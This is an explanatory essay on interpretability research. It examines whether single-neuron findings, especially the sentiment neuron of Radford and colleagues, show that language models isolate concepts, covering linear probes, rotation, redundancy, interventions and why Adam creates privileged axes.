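# Do single-neuron findings overstate how cleanly language models isolate concepts?

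## What would it mean for a model to isolate a concept in one neuron?

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers stand for. The simplest success would be to find one number that stands for one idea. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) seemed to have found such a number in a network they had trained on Amazon product reviews. One number out of 4,096 tracked whether a review was favourable. They called it the sentiment unit, and most people now call it the sentiment neuron.

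People often cite findings like this one as evidence that models keep each concept in its own separate place, and that a few labelled examples are therefore enough to extract a concept. Whether that follows depends on what it means for a model to "have a sentiment neuron". Making that phrase precise takes a little geometry.

### Units and directions

A neuron, or unit, computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and then applies an activation function. In a toy example from *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), the previous layer outputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the unit's weights for them are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. Multiplying each output by its weight and adding the results gives 0.666. The activation function in this example turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone, so 0.666 stays the same. Two other units in the same layer compute sums of 1.57 and −3.02,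 and the activation function turns −3.02 into 0. The layer's output is the list (0.67, 1.57, 0). An activation vector is a list like this one, containing the numbers a model holds at one layer for one position in the input.

"Neuron" refers to different parts in different models. In an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, an older design that processes text one step at a time and keeps a running state, a unit is one cell of that state, such as the sentiment neuron. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, have a block of MLP neurons in each layer, which work much like Feucht and Bau's example. They also have a residual stream, a running sum that the layers read from and add to, and each coordinate of that sum also counts as a unit.

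An activation vector with 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 axes, one per unit. These are the model's native axes. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of units: pick weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and the value of the vector h along the direction is w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … . Put a weight of 1 on one unit and 0 on all the others, and the direction is that unit. Every neuron is a direction, then, but hardly any direction is a neuron. (Hence the definition in *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025), where a neuron is an arrow of length one along one of the standard axes.)

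*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) describes two research traditions. One looks for specialised units, and the other recovers concepts from directions, which may involve many units or all of them. Work in both traditions has found sentiment, and *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that a single direction captures most of it across a range of models.

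### Linear probes

Researchers usually test whether activation vectors carry a concept at all by training a linear probe, a tool that *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced. They run the model, without changing it, on texts with known labels, such as favourable and unfavourable reviews, and save the activation vector h at some layer for each text. They then fit weights w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b is positive for as many favourable reviews as possible and negative for as many unfavourable ones as possible. The probe's accuracy is the share of reviews it classifies correctly in a separate set that was not used for fitting.

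According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Bürger and colleagues collected activations from Llama-3-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, while it processed true and false statements. After some pre-processing, their classifier used activations from layer 12 alone to distinguish true from false statements in a test set with 94% accuracy.

The held-out test matters because a probe over 4,096 units has 4,097 adjustable parameters, so with a few hundred examples it can fit nearly any set of labels, even random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends a further check from Hewitt and Liang, which is to train a second probe on random labels and measure how much better the real probe performs. Passing both tests shows only that the information is present, and the rest of the network may not use it.

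A single-neuron finding is also a probe result, from a probe with one nonzero weight. Feucht and Bau describe the general version, the k-sparse probe, which can use at most k units. When k = 1, fitting the probe means choosing a unit and a cut-off.

### What a rotation changes

In a hypothetical network with two units, unit 1 holds sentiment and unit 2 holds something unrelated, such as length. Each of four reviews is a point (x, y), where x is the activation of unit 1 and y is the activation of unit 2. Rotating the points by about 37 degrees sends each one to (0.8x − 0.6y, 0.6x + 0.8y).

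| Review | Before the rotation | After the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| favourable, long | (1, 2) | (−0.4, 2.2) |
| favourable, short | (1, −2) | (2, −1) |
| unfavourable, long | (−1, 2) | (−2, 1) |
| unfavourable, short | (−1, −2) | (0.4, −2.2) |

Before the rotation, the sign of the first number gives the sentiment of all four reviews. Afterwards, no cut-off on either the first or the second number classifies more than three of them correctly, so anyone who checked the units one at a time would report that this network has no sentiment neuron.

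But the rotation has lost no information. The distance between every pair of reviews is unchanged, so the two long reviews are still 2 apart. A probe that adds 0.8 times the first number to 0.6 times the second recovers the original values of 1, 1, −1 and −1 exactly.

This holds in any number of dimensions. If R is a rotation, then (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h, so every linear probe on the original points has a matching probe on the rotated points that gives the same scores, and vice versa. Rotation therefore does not change the best accuracy a linear probe can reach, so even high accuracy from an ordinary probe cannot show whether a concept lies along a single neuron's axis. Showing that requires a method that is sensitive to the axes, such as a probe restricted to one neuron.

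Experiments that alter units have the same problem. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, built a two-unit network that computes the logical "and" of two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its hidden units hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and the output is "true" when the units sum to more than 1.8. The network gives the right answer for every input. Suppose we give it (0, 1) but overwrite unit 1 with 0.60, the value that unit takes on (1, 1). If unit 1 held the first input, this would switch that input on and the answer would become "true". Instead the units sum to 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer stays "false". If we undo the rotation and overwrite the first coordinate there, the answer does become "true". The network therefore represents the two inputs separately, but along directions that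 don't line up with its individual units.

### Four properties in one phrase

Barez and colleagues describe an idealised neuron for the concept "blue" that meets three conditions. Its activation is large whenever the current word is "blue", it is close to zero otherwise, and raising or lowering it moves the model's output towards or away from blue things. People also tend to assume, without saying so, that the information about blue is nowhere else in the model. A neuron can meet any one of these four conditions and fail another.

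A unit is sufficient for a concept if it alone predicts the concept well, and selective if it responds to little besides the concept. The sentiment neuron is famous for being sufficient. But a unit that outputs 1 on favourable reviews, 0 on unfavourable ones, and 1 on any Python code would be sufficient, at least for reviews, without being selective. It would classify a test set of film reviews perfectly, and that test would not reveal its response to code.

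The opposite case is a unit that switches on only at the word "superb". It is highly selective for praise, but it misses most favourable reviews, so it is not sufficient. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined a similar unit in the image classifier AlexNet. It counts as a Monarch butterfly detector by a standard from earlier work, because 98% of the 60 images that activate it most are Monarchs. But that top group contains only 59 of the 1,241 Monarch images in the data. At the cut-off that best balances hits against false alarms, more than 99% of the images that pass it are not Monarchs. The 59 out of 1,241 is more telling than this last figure, because Monarchs make up only about one image in 580 and even a decent detector would mostly raise false alarms.

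A unit is exclusive if little information about the concept remains outside it. Two identical sentiment units would each be sufficient and selective, but neither would be exclusive, because a probe could do just as well using only the other. If one unit predicts sentiment correctly 60% of the time and the rest of the network does no better than chance, that unit is exclusive but hardly sufficient.

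A neuron can predict a concept well even if other neurons carry the same information. Radford and colleagues found that all 4,096 cells together predicted sentiment barely better than one cell did, and they suggested that this cell held almost all of the model's information about sentiment. But other cells could hold copies of that information, since copies wouldn't improve accuracy. Removing the neuron tests this directly. When Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, removed the sentiment neuron and trained a classifier on the other cells, accuracy on film reviews fell from 92.28% to 91.77%.

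All of this concerns information an outside observer can extract. A unit is causally used if altering it changes the model's behaviour in the way the concept would predict. A unit that tracks sentiment perfectly but whose outgoing weights are all zero is sufficient but not used, because nothing downstream depends on it. A unit can also be used without being sufficient, for example if its activation barely changes on ordinary text but forcing it to an extreme value makes the model write effusively.

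Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared methods for ranking units in M-BERT, a multilingual transformer with 768 residual-stream coordinates per layer. The method that was best at picking small sets of units for a probe did worse than its rivals when the experimenters altered the units each method had picked. The kind of alteration also made a large difference. For grammatical gender in Spanish, shifting 50 units in an early layer towards the average for the other gender made the model produce the right word in the wrong gender 37% of the time. Setting the same 50 units to zero never produced that error, and produced errors of any kind only 1% of the time.

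Zeroing can also miss information that the model uses. To delete a direction w from an activation vector h, one subtracts the part of h that lies along w, leaving h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w. For a single neuron, this means setting its activation to zero. If behaviour then changes as expected, the model was probably using the deleted information. If nothing changes, the model may still have been using the information and now be relying on a second copy, as Barez and colleagues point out. A null result is therefore weak evidence about use until one knows whether the unit was the only one carrying the information.

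Here, a concept is isolated when some unit or direction is sufficient, selective and exclusive for it. In the rotated toy network, the direction (0.8, 0.6) has all three properties for sentiment and neither unit has any of them, so the network isolates sentiment, but not in a single neuron.

### Labels are a separate matter

A fifth claim is that a few labels are enough to extract a concept, which depends on the learner as well as the representation. Radford and colleagues matched some earlier systems with as few as a dozen labelled examples, and pointed to their use of an L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights and so favours probes that rely on few units. In the toy network, the perfect probe's absolute weights sum to 1 on the native axes and 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 after the rotation, so a learner with this penalty learns the concept more easily when it sits on one unit. A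 learner with no preference among axes does equally well on both versions, however many labels it gets. Barez and colleagues describe a similar change in research on probes, from asking "can we extract it?" to "how easily can we extract it?", and the answer to the second question depends on the learner.

The labels must also single out the intended concept. If the favourable reviews in a small sample all happen to be shorter than the unfavourable ones, a probe for length fits the sample as well as a probe for sentiment.

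The first question is whether single-neuron findings reflect concepts that models isolate or the way people build and train networks. In the residual stream, the mathematics gives no reason for a coordinate to matter more than a random direction. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that the coordinates do stand out in practice, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a standard algorithm for updating a network's weights. That explanation has nothing to do with what any concept means. The second question is what we can infer about the number of labels a concept needs from finding it on a neuron, or along a direction that isn't a neuron.

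## What did the sentiment neuron experiment show?

Radford and colleagues came across the sentiment neuron while testing whether a network that only learns to predict text would learn a good representation of sentiment without being told which reviews were favourable. Earlier systems of this kind had learned from novels and then done less well on reviews of consumer goods, and they suspected that this mismatch was part of the reason. So they trained their network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, written between 1996 and 2014, which were close to the text they planned to test it on.

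### The model and the probe

The network reads a review one byte at a time (usually one character in English) and, after each byte, gives a probability for every possible next byte. It is a multiplicative LSTM, a variant whose rule for updating its state depends on the latest byte, and it has one layer of 4,096 units. A single training pass through the reviews took about a month on four graphics processors. By the end, the model needed 1.12 bits per byte, compared with 8 for a model that gave all 256 byte values equal probability.

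The researchers then froze the network and used it to turn labelled texts into lists of numbers. For each text, they set the state to zero, fed the text in, and kept the values of the 4,096 cells after the last byte, squashed to lie between −1 and 1. They trained a logistic regression, a linear probe that converts its score into a probability, on these lists. They used an L1 penalty because it worked better than the more usual penalty on squared weights when labels were very scarce.

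That choice led OpenAI's team to the neuron. *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that they noticed the fitted probe used surprisingly few units, looked at the weights, and found one unit that was highly predictive by itself. Chada (2017), in *Sentiment Neuron*, repeated this step with the released model and a different set of reviews, from Yelp, and also found one weight much larger than the rest, at unit 2388.

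### How well one unit predicts sentiment

The best-known result comes from IMDB, a set of full-length film reviews. When Radford and colleagues plotted the unit's final value for each review, the values formed two humps, one mostly favourable and one mostly unfavourable. A cut-off between them classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, while a probe using all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. A strong system based on counts of short word sequences had scored 91.87%, and the best system of the time 94.09%.

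The unit does best relative to the rest of the network on IMDB. Donnelly and Roegiest took the released weights and trained probes on IMDB and three sets of shorter texts. SST (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank) and MR contain sentences from film reviews, and CR contains customer reviews of products. Donnelly and Roegiest split the data themselves, which may be why their IMDB figures are a little lower than the original ones.

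| Units available to the probe | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| The sentiment unit only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |

Using all 4,096 units instead of one raises accuracy by about 3 points on the short texts in SST, compared with 0.8 points on IMDB. The additional units remove about 28% of the single unit's errors on SST and about 10% on IMDB. One unit may be enough for long reviews because they usually repeat their verdict, while a single sentence gives the model less evidence.

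The single unit is still sufficient to classify sentiment with 84% to 92% accuracy, which is remarkable for a network trained without sentiment labels. But the result people tend to remember, that the unit nearly matched the full network, holds only on IMDB.

### Does the unit come back when someone retrains the model?

The sentiment neuron finding replicates, with some conditions. In a later version of their paper, Radford and colleagues trained a second model that differed only in how they parameterised the weights. Its best single unit scored 92.42% on IMDB. A model in NVIDIA's code release *sentiment_discovery* reproduces the original design and has its own sentiment unit, at position 1285. In a master's project at the University of Freiburg, Carvalho trained an ordinary LSTM with half as many units on about 65 million reviews and found a sentiment unit at position 981. All three models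 below show a similar gap on SST.

| Model | All units, SST | One unit, SST |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights, as tested by Donnelly and Roegiest | 91.76% | 88.52% |
| *sentiment_discovery* | 91.27% | 86.71% |
| Carvalho | 84.8% | 80% |

The sign of the unit varies between trained models. A positive value means a favourable review in the original model but an unfavourable one in Carvalho's. The NVIDIA team got both signs from different training runs, and Donnelly and Roegiest also got the opposite sign when they retrained the model. This is expected, because the sign has no effect on what an LSTM computes. Flipping the sign of one cell's input and of every weight that reads from that cell leaves the network's predictions unchanged. The unit's position in the list is arbitrary for a similar reason. The reversed sign is therefore not evidence against the finding, but it matters to anyone who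 wants to use the unit without labels.

The amount of training text matters more. Denk (2018), in *Finding Semantic Units in Deep Language Models*, trained LSTMs on 0.2 million, 2 million and 20 million Amazon reviews. No sentiment unit appeared at 0.2 million, and results improved with more data, up to about 87% on SST with all units. Puri, Kirby and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Language Modeling*, did not look at single units, but across their many retrainings of the 4,096-unit model, sentiment accuracy tended to be higher when the model predicted text better. Runs that ended near 1.1 bits per byte reached around 90% on SST using the whole state. A run that trained badly and stopped at 1.38 bits reached 75.2%, and one at 1.476 bits reached 65.4%.

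Denk also looked for units that track spam and mood. A model trained on about 23,000 emails had a unit that detected spam, though with lopsided results. A model trained on about 58,000 song lyrics had no unit for whether a song was happy or sad. The lyrics result is hard to interpret. Mood may be harder for a network to put on one unit, or there may have been too few lyrics, given that 200,000 reviews were not enough for sentiment. The spam unit at least shows that there is no fixed minimum amount of text for such units to appear.

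### How many labels did it take?

SST has 6,920 labelled training sentences. Radford and colleagues trained their probe on samples of different sizes, averaged the accuracy over 100 runs, and recorded how many labels the probe needed to match earlier systems that had used all 6,920. OpenAI reports that the probe matched a convolutional network with only 11 labels, and that with 232 it matched an ensemble of 30 models that had held the record at 90.2% accuracy. With the full set, the probe reached 91.8%.

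These label counts are for the L1 probe with access to all 4,096 units, not for the sentiment unit alone, which scores well below 90.2% on SST with the full training set. With the full training set, the probe in *sentiment_discovery* gave nonzero weight to 107 units. The L1 penalty makes it likely that the probe relies heavily on the sentiment unit when labels are few, but neither the paper nor the blog post includes a curve of accuracy against label count for the unit alone or for the network without it. Because 11 labels is an average over many draws, a probe trained on an unlucky sample of 11 sentences could do a good deal worse.

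On the Yelp set of 598,000 reviews, accuracy levelled off after about ten labels. Using ten thousand times as many labels raised it by only a little over one point, to 95.22%. A linear classifier that uses the 500,000 most common word sequences did slightly better, at 95.64%. Radford and colleagues call this plateau a capacity ceiling. They suggest that a model of product reviews has learned little about hospitality or location, that it focuses on the last few sentences of a long text, and that more labels eventually stop improving a linear probe on a frozen network.

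Chada classified Yelp reviews by the sign of the sentiment unit, without any fitting, and got about 93.67% accuracy. A linear model trained on the whole dataset reached 94.86%. Training on the Yelp labels therefore added only about 1.2 percentage points over the sign of one unit, which fits the early plateau.

Chada describes this as classification with zero labelled data, which slightly overstates the result, because he used labelled reviews to fit the probe that located the unit among 4,096. The method also requires knowing that positive values go with favourable reviews. Carvalho's unit has the opposite sign, so the same rule would get about 20% right instead of 80%. A handful of labels is enough to determine the sign, and perhaps to find the unit too.

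The probe needed few labels partly because the model was trained on a vast amount of text in which sentiment matters. On two tasks further from reviews, the same probe did worse than existing systems even with all the labels. On SUBJ, where the task is to separate subjective sentences from objective ones, it scored 94.6% against 95.5% for the best supervised system. On MPQA it scored 88.5% against 93.3%. MPQA's labels mark opinions as positive or negative, which is almost the same concept as sentiment, but its phrases come from news text and the model was trained only on reviews. The model also did poorly at judging how closely two image captions are related in meaning.

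Even within reviews, the model's advantage was limited to telling favourable from unfavourable ones. On the version of SST with finer grades of sentiment, it scored 52.9%, just below the 53.6% that another system had reached. Radford and colleagues call this confusing, given the model's large lead on the two-way task.

### What else does the unit respond to?

There is little evidence on whether the unit is selective. Nearly everything we know about its behaviour comes from reviews, and nobody in this line of work reports running it over news, fiction or computer code to see what activates it. The MPQA result does set a rough limit. A probe that can use the unit along with everything else still falls well short there, so the unit isn't a general detector of approval that works in any kind of text.

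Within a review, the neuron behaves like a running estimate of tone. In OpenAI's example, a sentence says that 99.8 percent of something "got lost in the film". The neuron's value drops after "lost" and drops further when the sentence ends, although "in the film" has no sentiment of its own. Chada saw the same jumps at full stops. In one favourable review, the neuron stayed positive through words like "expensive", so it isn't just counting good and bad words.

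The unit also makes mistakes. In one Yelp review that Chada examined, the writer opens with sarcasm, complains at length, and ends by praising a different restaurant. The unit's value was positive for both the sarcasm and the praise. The praise is sincere but isn't about the business under review, so a unit that responds to tone gets the review's sentiment wrong. In another review full of plain complaints, the value stayed positive throughout, and Chada could find no reason for this. Carvalho's unit classed a sentence beginning "Sometimes, nothing satisfies like" as negative, presumably because of the wording.

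Donnelly and Roegiest tested how far the end of a text can override the rest. They added one word, "Wonderful" or "Terrible", to the end of every test example and ran the trained probes again. On SST, the accuracy of the probe on the final state, after the last byte, fell from 91.76% to 52.17% with the positive word and to 72.16% with the negative one. One word made little difference on the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten words lowered accuracy to 50.30% and 53.17%. A probe trained on the average state over the whole text stayed at about 89% on SST with either word.

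This is a serious weakness in the classifier, but the test used all 4,096 units of the final state, so it did not measure how the sentiment unit would perform alone. That unit probably has the same weakness, since strongly worded phrases visibly change its activation, but the problem could also come from other units with large weights.

Following the latest tone makes sense for a network trained to predict text, because the next few words depend more on the mood of the current passage than on the overall verdict.

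### Is the information anywhere else?

Radford and colleagues suggested that one unit holds almost all the sentiment information, based on the 0.58-point gap on IMDB. Donnelly and Roegiest reply that other units hold a meaningful amount. The small gap is compatible with other units holding copies of the same information, which can be shown exactly with a little information theory.

Let S be the sentiment of a review, U the value of the sentiment unit, and V the values of all the other units. Write I(S; U) for the information that U gives about S, meaning how much knowing U reduces our uncertainty about S. Then

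I(S; U, V) = I(S; U) + I(S; V | U).

The last term is what the other units add for someone who already knows U. A small gap between one unit and all units suggests that this term is small. It puts no limit on I(S; V), which is what the other units would tell someone who did not know U. If V contains a perfect copy of U, the last term is zero and I(S; V) is as large as I(S; U). (Accuracy is only a rough stand-in for information, but the logic carries over.)

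A small gap can also arise when neither the full set of units nor the top unit carries much information about the concept. In a preliminary run on song lyrics, Denk got 62% with all units and 61% with the top unit. That gap is about as small as the one on IMDB, but it doesn't show that the network had isolated mood.

Deleting the unit and retraining the probe tests I(S; V) directly. Accuracy falls by about half a point on three datasets and rises by 0.11 points on SST (bottom row of the first table). The other units can therefore replace the sentiment unit almost completely, at least for a probe trained on thousands of labeled examples.

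Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 100 units at random, trained a probe on them with the SST labels, and repeated this 1,000 times. Most of the probes beat the sentiment unit, whose score lay in the lower tail of the distribution. A random set of 100 has only a 2.4% chance of including the sentiment unit, so its presence in a few sets cannot explain the result. They then trained a probe on each unit separately and found that some other units rivalled the sentiment unit. Sentiment is clearly not exclusive to that unit, and since isolation requires exclusivity, the network does not isolate sentiment there.

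The evidence is much weaker for their further suggestion that the unit may hinder classification. The gain of 0.11 points on SST amounts to about two sentences in the test set. When they deleted each of the 4,096 units in turn, the best result was 92.15%, but the largest of 4,096 small fluctuations will nearly always look like an improvement.

The comparison with random sets is also limited, because the probe on 100 units had thousands of labels with which to fit its 100 weights. With 11 labels, it would have far more weights than examples, while a cut-off on one known unit would need hardly any labels. So the random sets show that information about sentiment is widespread, but not whether a learner with few labels could use it without the sentiment unit. Redrawing the label curve with that unit deleted would test this, but Donnelly and Roegiest did not do so.

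Arbitrarily chosen units often score well elsewhere too. Antverg and Belinkov compared two kinds of probe on grammatical attributes in M-BERT, across 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. In more than half of them, one kind of probe, given enough units, did better with random or even bottom-ranked units than the other kind did with its own top-ranked ones. A probe's score therefore depends on the quality of the classifier as well as the choice of units.

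### Does the model use it?

Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the classifier's inputs, but the language model kept running with all its units intact. Their result therefore can't show how much the model relies on the unit when it writes, if at all.

Radford and colleagues fixed the unit's value at +1 or −1 at every step while the model generated reviews. In the random samples they published, the model praised trousers and a hammock when the unit was at +1, and complained about a missing barcode and a broken product when it was at −1. They concluded that the unit strongly influences what the model writes, and OpenAI described it as "a direct dial" for sentiment.

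The samples are less uniform than that phrase suggests. One of the negative ones opens with "Great little item" before turning to a complaint. In the later version of the paper, Radford and colleagues say the effect is noticeable, but negative samples sometimes contain positive sentences. They suggest this is because the training data has more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. Neither version includes a count of how often the intervention works.

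*Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (Adelani, Mai and colleagues, 2019) measured how often generated reviews had the intended sentiment, with and without fixing the sentiment neuron, using a multiplicative LSTM the same size as the original. The model generated 20 new reviews from each of 1,000 real Amazon reviews and 1,000 real Yelp reviews. A separate classifier, about 96% accurate on real reviews, then checked whether each new review had the same sentiment as its source. On Amazon, fixing the neuron to the desired sentiment raised the match rate from 63.2% to 70.7%. On Yelp, the rate went from 71.0% to 70.1%, a difference well within the margin of error.

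The intervention had a real effect on Amazon text but no detectable effect on Yelp text, and in both cases roughly three in ten reviews still had the wrong sentiment. Some of those may be classifier errors, since the classifier was run on machine-written text that sometimes wandered off topic. Even so, the intervention seems to influence sentiment without reliably controlling it.

Other units may have a similar influence. Unit 801 also had a fairly large weight in Chada's probe, and when he fixed the unit at −1, the model produced a glowing film review. One sample is weak evidence, especially from a model trained mostly on favourable reviews, but it is consistent with the redundancy found with the probes.

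Forcing the sentiment unit to a chosen value can shift the model's output in the expected direction, at least on product reviews, so the unit can causally affect the output. This does not show how much the model depends on the unit in ordinary operation. To measure that, one would hold the unit at its average value while the model reads real reviews, and check whether the model's predictions get worse where the writer's opinion matters.

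## Why would training place a concept on a single neuron?

Retrained models repeatedly represented sentiment on a single cell. A direction picked at random in a space with 4,096 axes, one per cell, would almost never lie close to any of them, so something about the network or its training must make the axes different from other directions. Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis. It can come from the operations that make up the network or from the algorithm that updates its weights.

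### Operations that act on one unit at a time

Between its linear steps, an MLP applies an activation function to each number separately, and rotating the numbers before this function can give a different result from rotating them afterwards. In the toy network used earlier to explain rotation, the favourable, long review was the point (1, 2), and rotating it gave (−0.4, 2.2). Suppose the activation function turns negative numbers into zero. It doesn't change (1, 2), so applying it first and then rotating gives (−0.4, 2.2). Rotating first and then applying it gives (0, 2.2).

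In a network with no activation function, one could apply a rotation R to the hidden units, undo it in the next layer's weights, and get the same output, because W₂Rᵀ·RW₁x = W₂W₁x. With an activation function φ, the rotated network computes W₂Rᵀφ(RW₁x), which is generally a different function from W₂φ(W₁x). The architecture of an MLP therefore distinguishes its hidden neurons from other directions in the hidden space. Reordering the neurons can still be undone in the next layer's weights, and so can flipping their signs if φ is a function like tanh, for which φ(−x) = −φ(x).

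This shows that the axes are special, but not that activations cluster around them. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* tested that with small autoencoders, networks that compress images and then reconstruct them. Their activation functions acted along a chosen set of directions instead of along the units. In one experiment, the compressed layer had 24 units, and tanh acted along 48 directions. After training, the activation vectors clustered around the chosen directions and showed no alignment with the units. The networks were trained by gradient descent with momentum, which has no preferred axes, so the activation function alone was enough to cause the clustering.

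A follow-up, Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, removed the special directions altogether. Ordinary tanh squashes each coordinate separately. Bird compared it with a version that squashes only the length of the whole vector:

f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) · x/‖x‖

The two functions agree exactly for any vector that lies on an axis, but the second one treats all directions alike. With ordinary tanh, the autoencoders' activation vectors tended to form discrete clusters around the axes. With the second function, they were spread more continuously. Preliminary results also linked the clustering to slightly worse reconstructions, so it doesn't seem to be needed to represent the images. These tiny image models are very different from language models, but they do show that axis-aligned structure can come from the choice of activation function.

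### Each LSTM cell has its own forget gate

An LSTM has elementwise operations too, in the rule that updates its memory. The standard rule is

c_t = f_t * c_(t−1) + i_t * g_t

where * multiplies two lists entry by entry. The list c_t holds the values of all the cells after step t, and g_t is new content that the network has just computed. The input gate i_t scales the new content. The forget gate f_t contains a number between 0 and 1 for each cell, which is the fraction of its old value that the cell keeps. For cell number j, the rule is

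c_t[j] = f_t[j] × c_(t−1)[j] + i_t[j] × g_t[j]

so each cell has its own forget gate, and no other cell's old value enters the sum directly. (Other cells do influence the gates and the new content.) The multiplicative LSTM changes how the network computes the gates, but keeps this rule.

A cell whose forget gate stays at 0.999 keeps half of a stored value for about 690 bytes, or more than a hundred words of English. At 0.9, half the value is gone after seven bytes, or roughly one word. If a network stores one quantity as equal values on two cells with these gates, then twenty bytes later the first cell has kept 98% of its value and the second only 12%, so the stored vector points in a different direction. In rotated coordinates, the same update would need a full matrix that mixes the cells, unless all the forget gates were equal.

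It is reasonable to infer that the update rule favoured putting a slowly changing quantity, such as the tone of a review, on one cell with a forget gate near 1. The network would then need to learn only one set of gate weights. To spread the quantity over many cells, it would have to coordinate their gates. However, Radford and colleagues did not report the sentiment unit's gate values, and the update rule also allows several cells with similar gates to share a quantity or hold copies of it. Donnelly and Roegiest's deletion test suggests that some such redundancy exists.

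### The residual stream should have no special axes

A transformer's residual stream is a different case from its MLP neurons. Every layer reads from it and writes to it through a matrix of weights, and no activation function acts on the stream itself. One can rotate the stream, multiply the compensating rotation into every matrix that reads or writes, and get the same model. (A normalisation step called LayerNorm is a small exception.)

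Elhage and colleagues calculate that if a feature points in an arbitrary direction in a stream with d coordinates, each coordinate should get about 1/√d of the feature's magnitude. For their 200-million-parameter model, which had 1,280 coordinates, that would be about one thirty-sixth. Instead, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that reached extreme values somewhere in the test text. Tim Dettmers had already reported such outlier dimensions in large transformers, with values up to 20 times those of any other coordinate.

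Kurtosis measures this without requiring a cut-off for "extreme". For a list of numbers with mean zero, it is the average fourth power divided by the square of the average second power, so a few very large entries raise it sharply. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of an activation vector should look like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when the same activation vectors were randomly rotated, so the extreme values were tied to the native axes.

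Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes of the heavy tails. LayerNorm gives each coordinate its own learned scale, but the tails remained heavy in a model trained with a single scale for all coordinates. Rounding errors in computer arithmetic also depend on the axes, but rotating a finished model barely changed its loss.

Their most informative experiment inserted fixed random rotations during training wherever a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. When all layers shared one rotation, kurtosis in the stream was about 3, and the heavy tails appeared in the coordinates that the layers' weights used. When each read and write had its own rotation, the tails almost disappeared everywhere. Both models predicted text as well as the ordinary one, so a transformer doesn't need outliers to perform well. When outliers do occur, they appear in the coordinates in which the weights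 are stored. The main remaining operation that depended on those coordinates was the Adam optimizer.

### Why Adam has preferred axes and gradient descent does not

Gradient descent updates the weights w by subtracting a multiple of the gradient of the loss, w′ = w − η∇L(w), where η is the step size. Suppose we describe the same weights in rotated coordinates, z = Rw. The loss as a function of z is L(Rᵀz), and its gradient is R∇L(w). One step therefore gives

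z′ = Rw − ηR∇L(w) = R(w − η∇L(w)) = Rw′

which is the original step, rotated. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, give this proof and note that it also holds with momentum. If the starting weights are equally likely in every orientation and the architecture has no preferred axes, then gradient descent has no way to introduce any.

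Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, m of the gradient and v of the squared gradient, and moves each weight by −ηm/(√v + ε), where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant. The division gives weights with small gradients larger steps relative to their gradients. On the first step, m/√v is the sign of the gradient. So if two weights have gradient (1, 0.1), Adam moves them in proportion to (1, 1), while gradient descent moves them in proportion to (1, 0.1). If we rotate the coordinates as in the toy network, the gradient becomes (0.74, 0.68). Adam again steps in proportion to (1, 1), but that step is (1.4, 0.2) in the original coordinates, so the rotation changes Adam's update even though the problem is the same.

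Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, explains that Adam depends on the choice of basis because it squares each entry of the gradient. Squaring and then rotating gives a different result from rotating and then squaring, except when the rotation only reorders coordinates or flips their signs, which leaves Adam's behaviour unchanged. Singh also trained pairs of transformers that started out computing the same function but whose attention-head weights were rotated relative to each other. Under Adam, each pair diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the weight products that determine attention differed by 56%. The pairs stayed together under gradient descent and under a version of Adam that divides every weight's update by one shared number. The divergence therefore comes from giving each coordinate its own adaptive step size, not from adaptive step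 sizes in general.

The axes also affect how well Adam works. When Maes and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with Adam in randomly rotated coordinates, training was 16% slower. The slowdown was 96% for a vision transformer, while ResNet-50, an older kind of image network, was hardly affected. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) also reports significantly worse training of a GPT-2 under rotation. In the experiments by Maes and colleagues, rotations that mixed only the weights leading into the same neuron did no harm. Adam's coordinate system may therefore help because it keeps different neurons' weights separate.

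All this makes Adam a plausible cause, but it doesn't explain why features would end up on the axes. In the two-weight example, Adam's first step points halfway between the two axes.

### Experiments that change the optimizer

Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter transformer on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. They report that excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed at about 0 with SGD, though SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence about Adam for a model of this size, but they leave open how exactly Adam aligns features with the axes.

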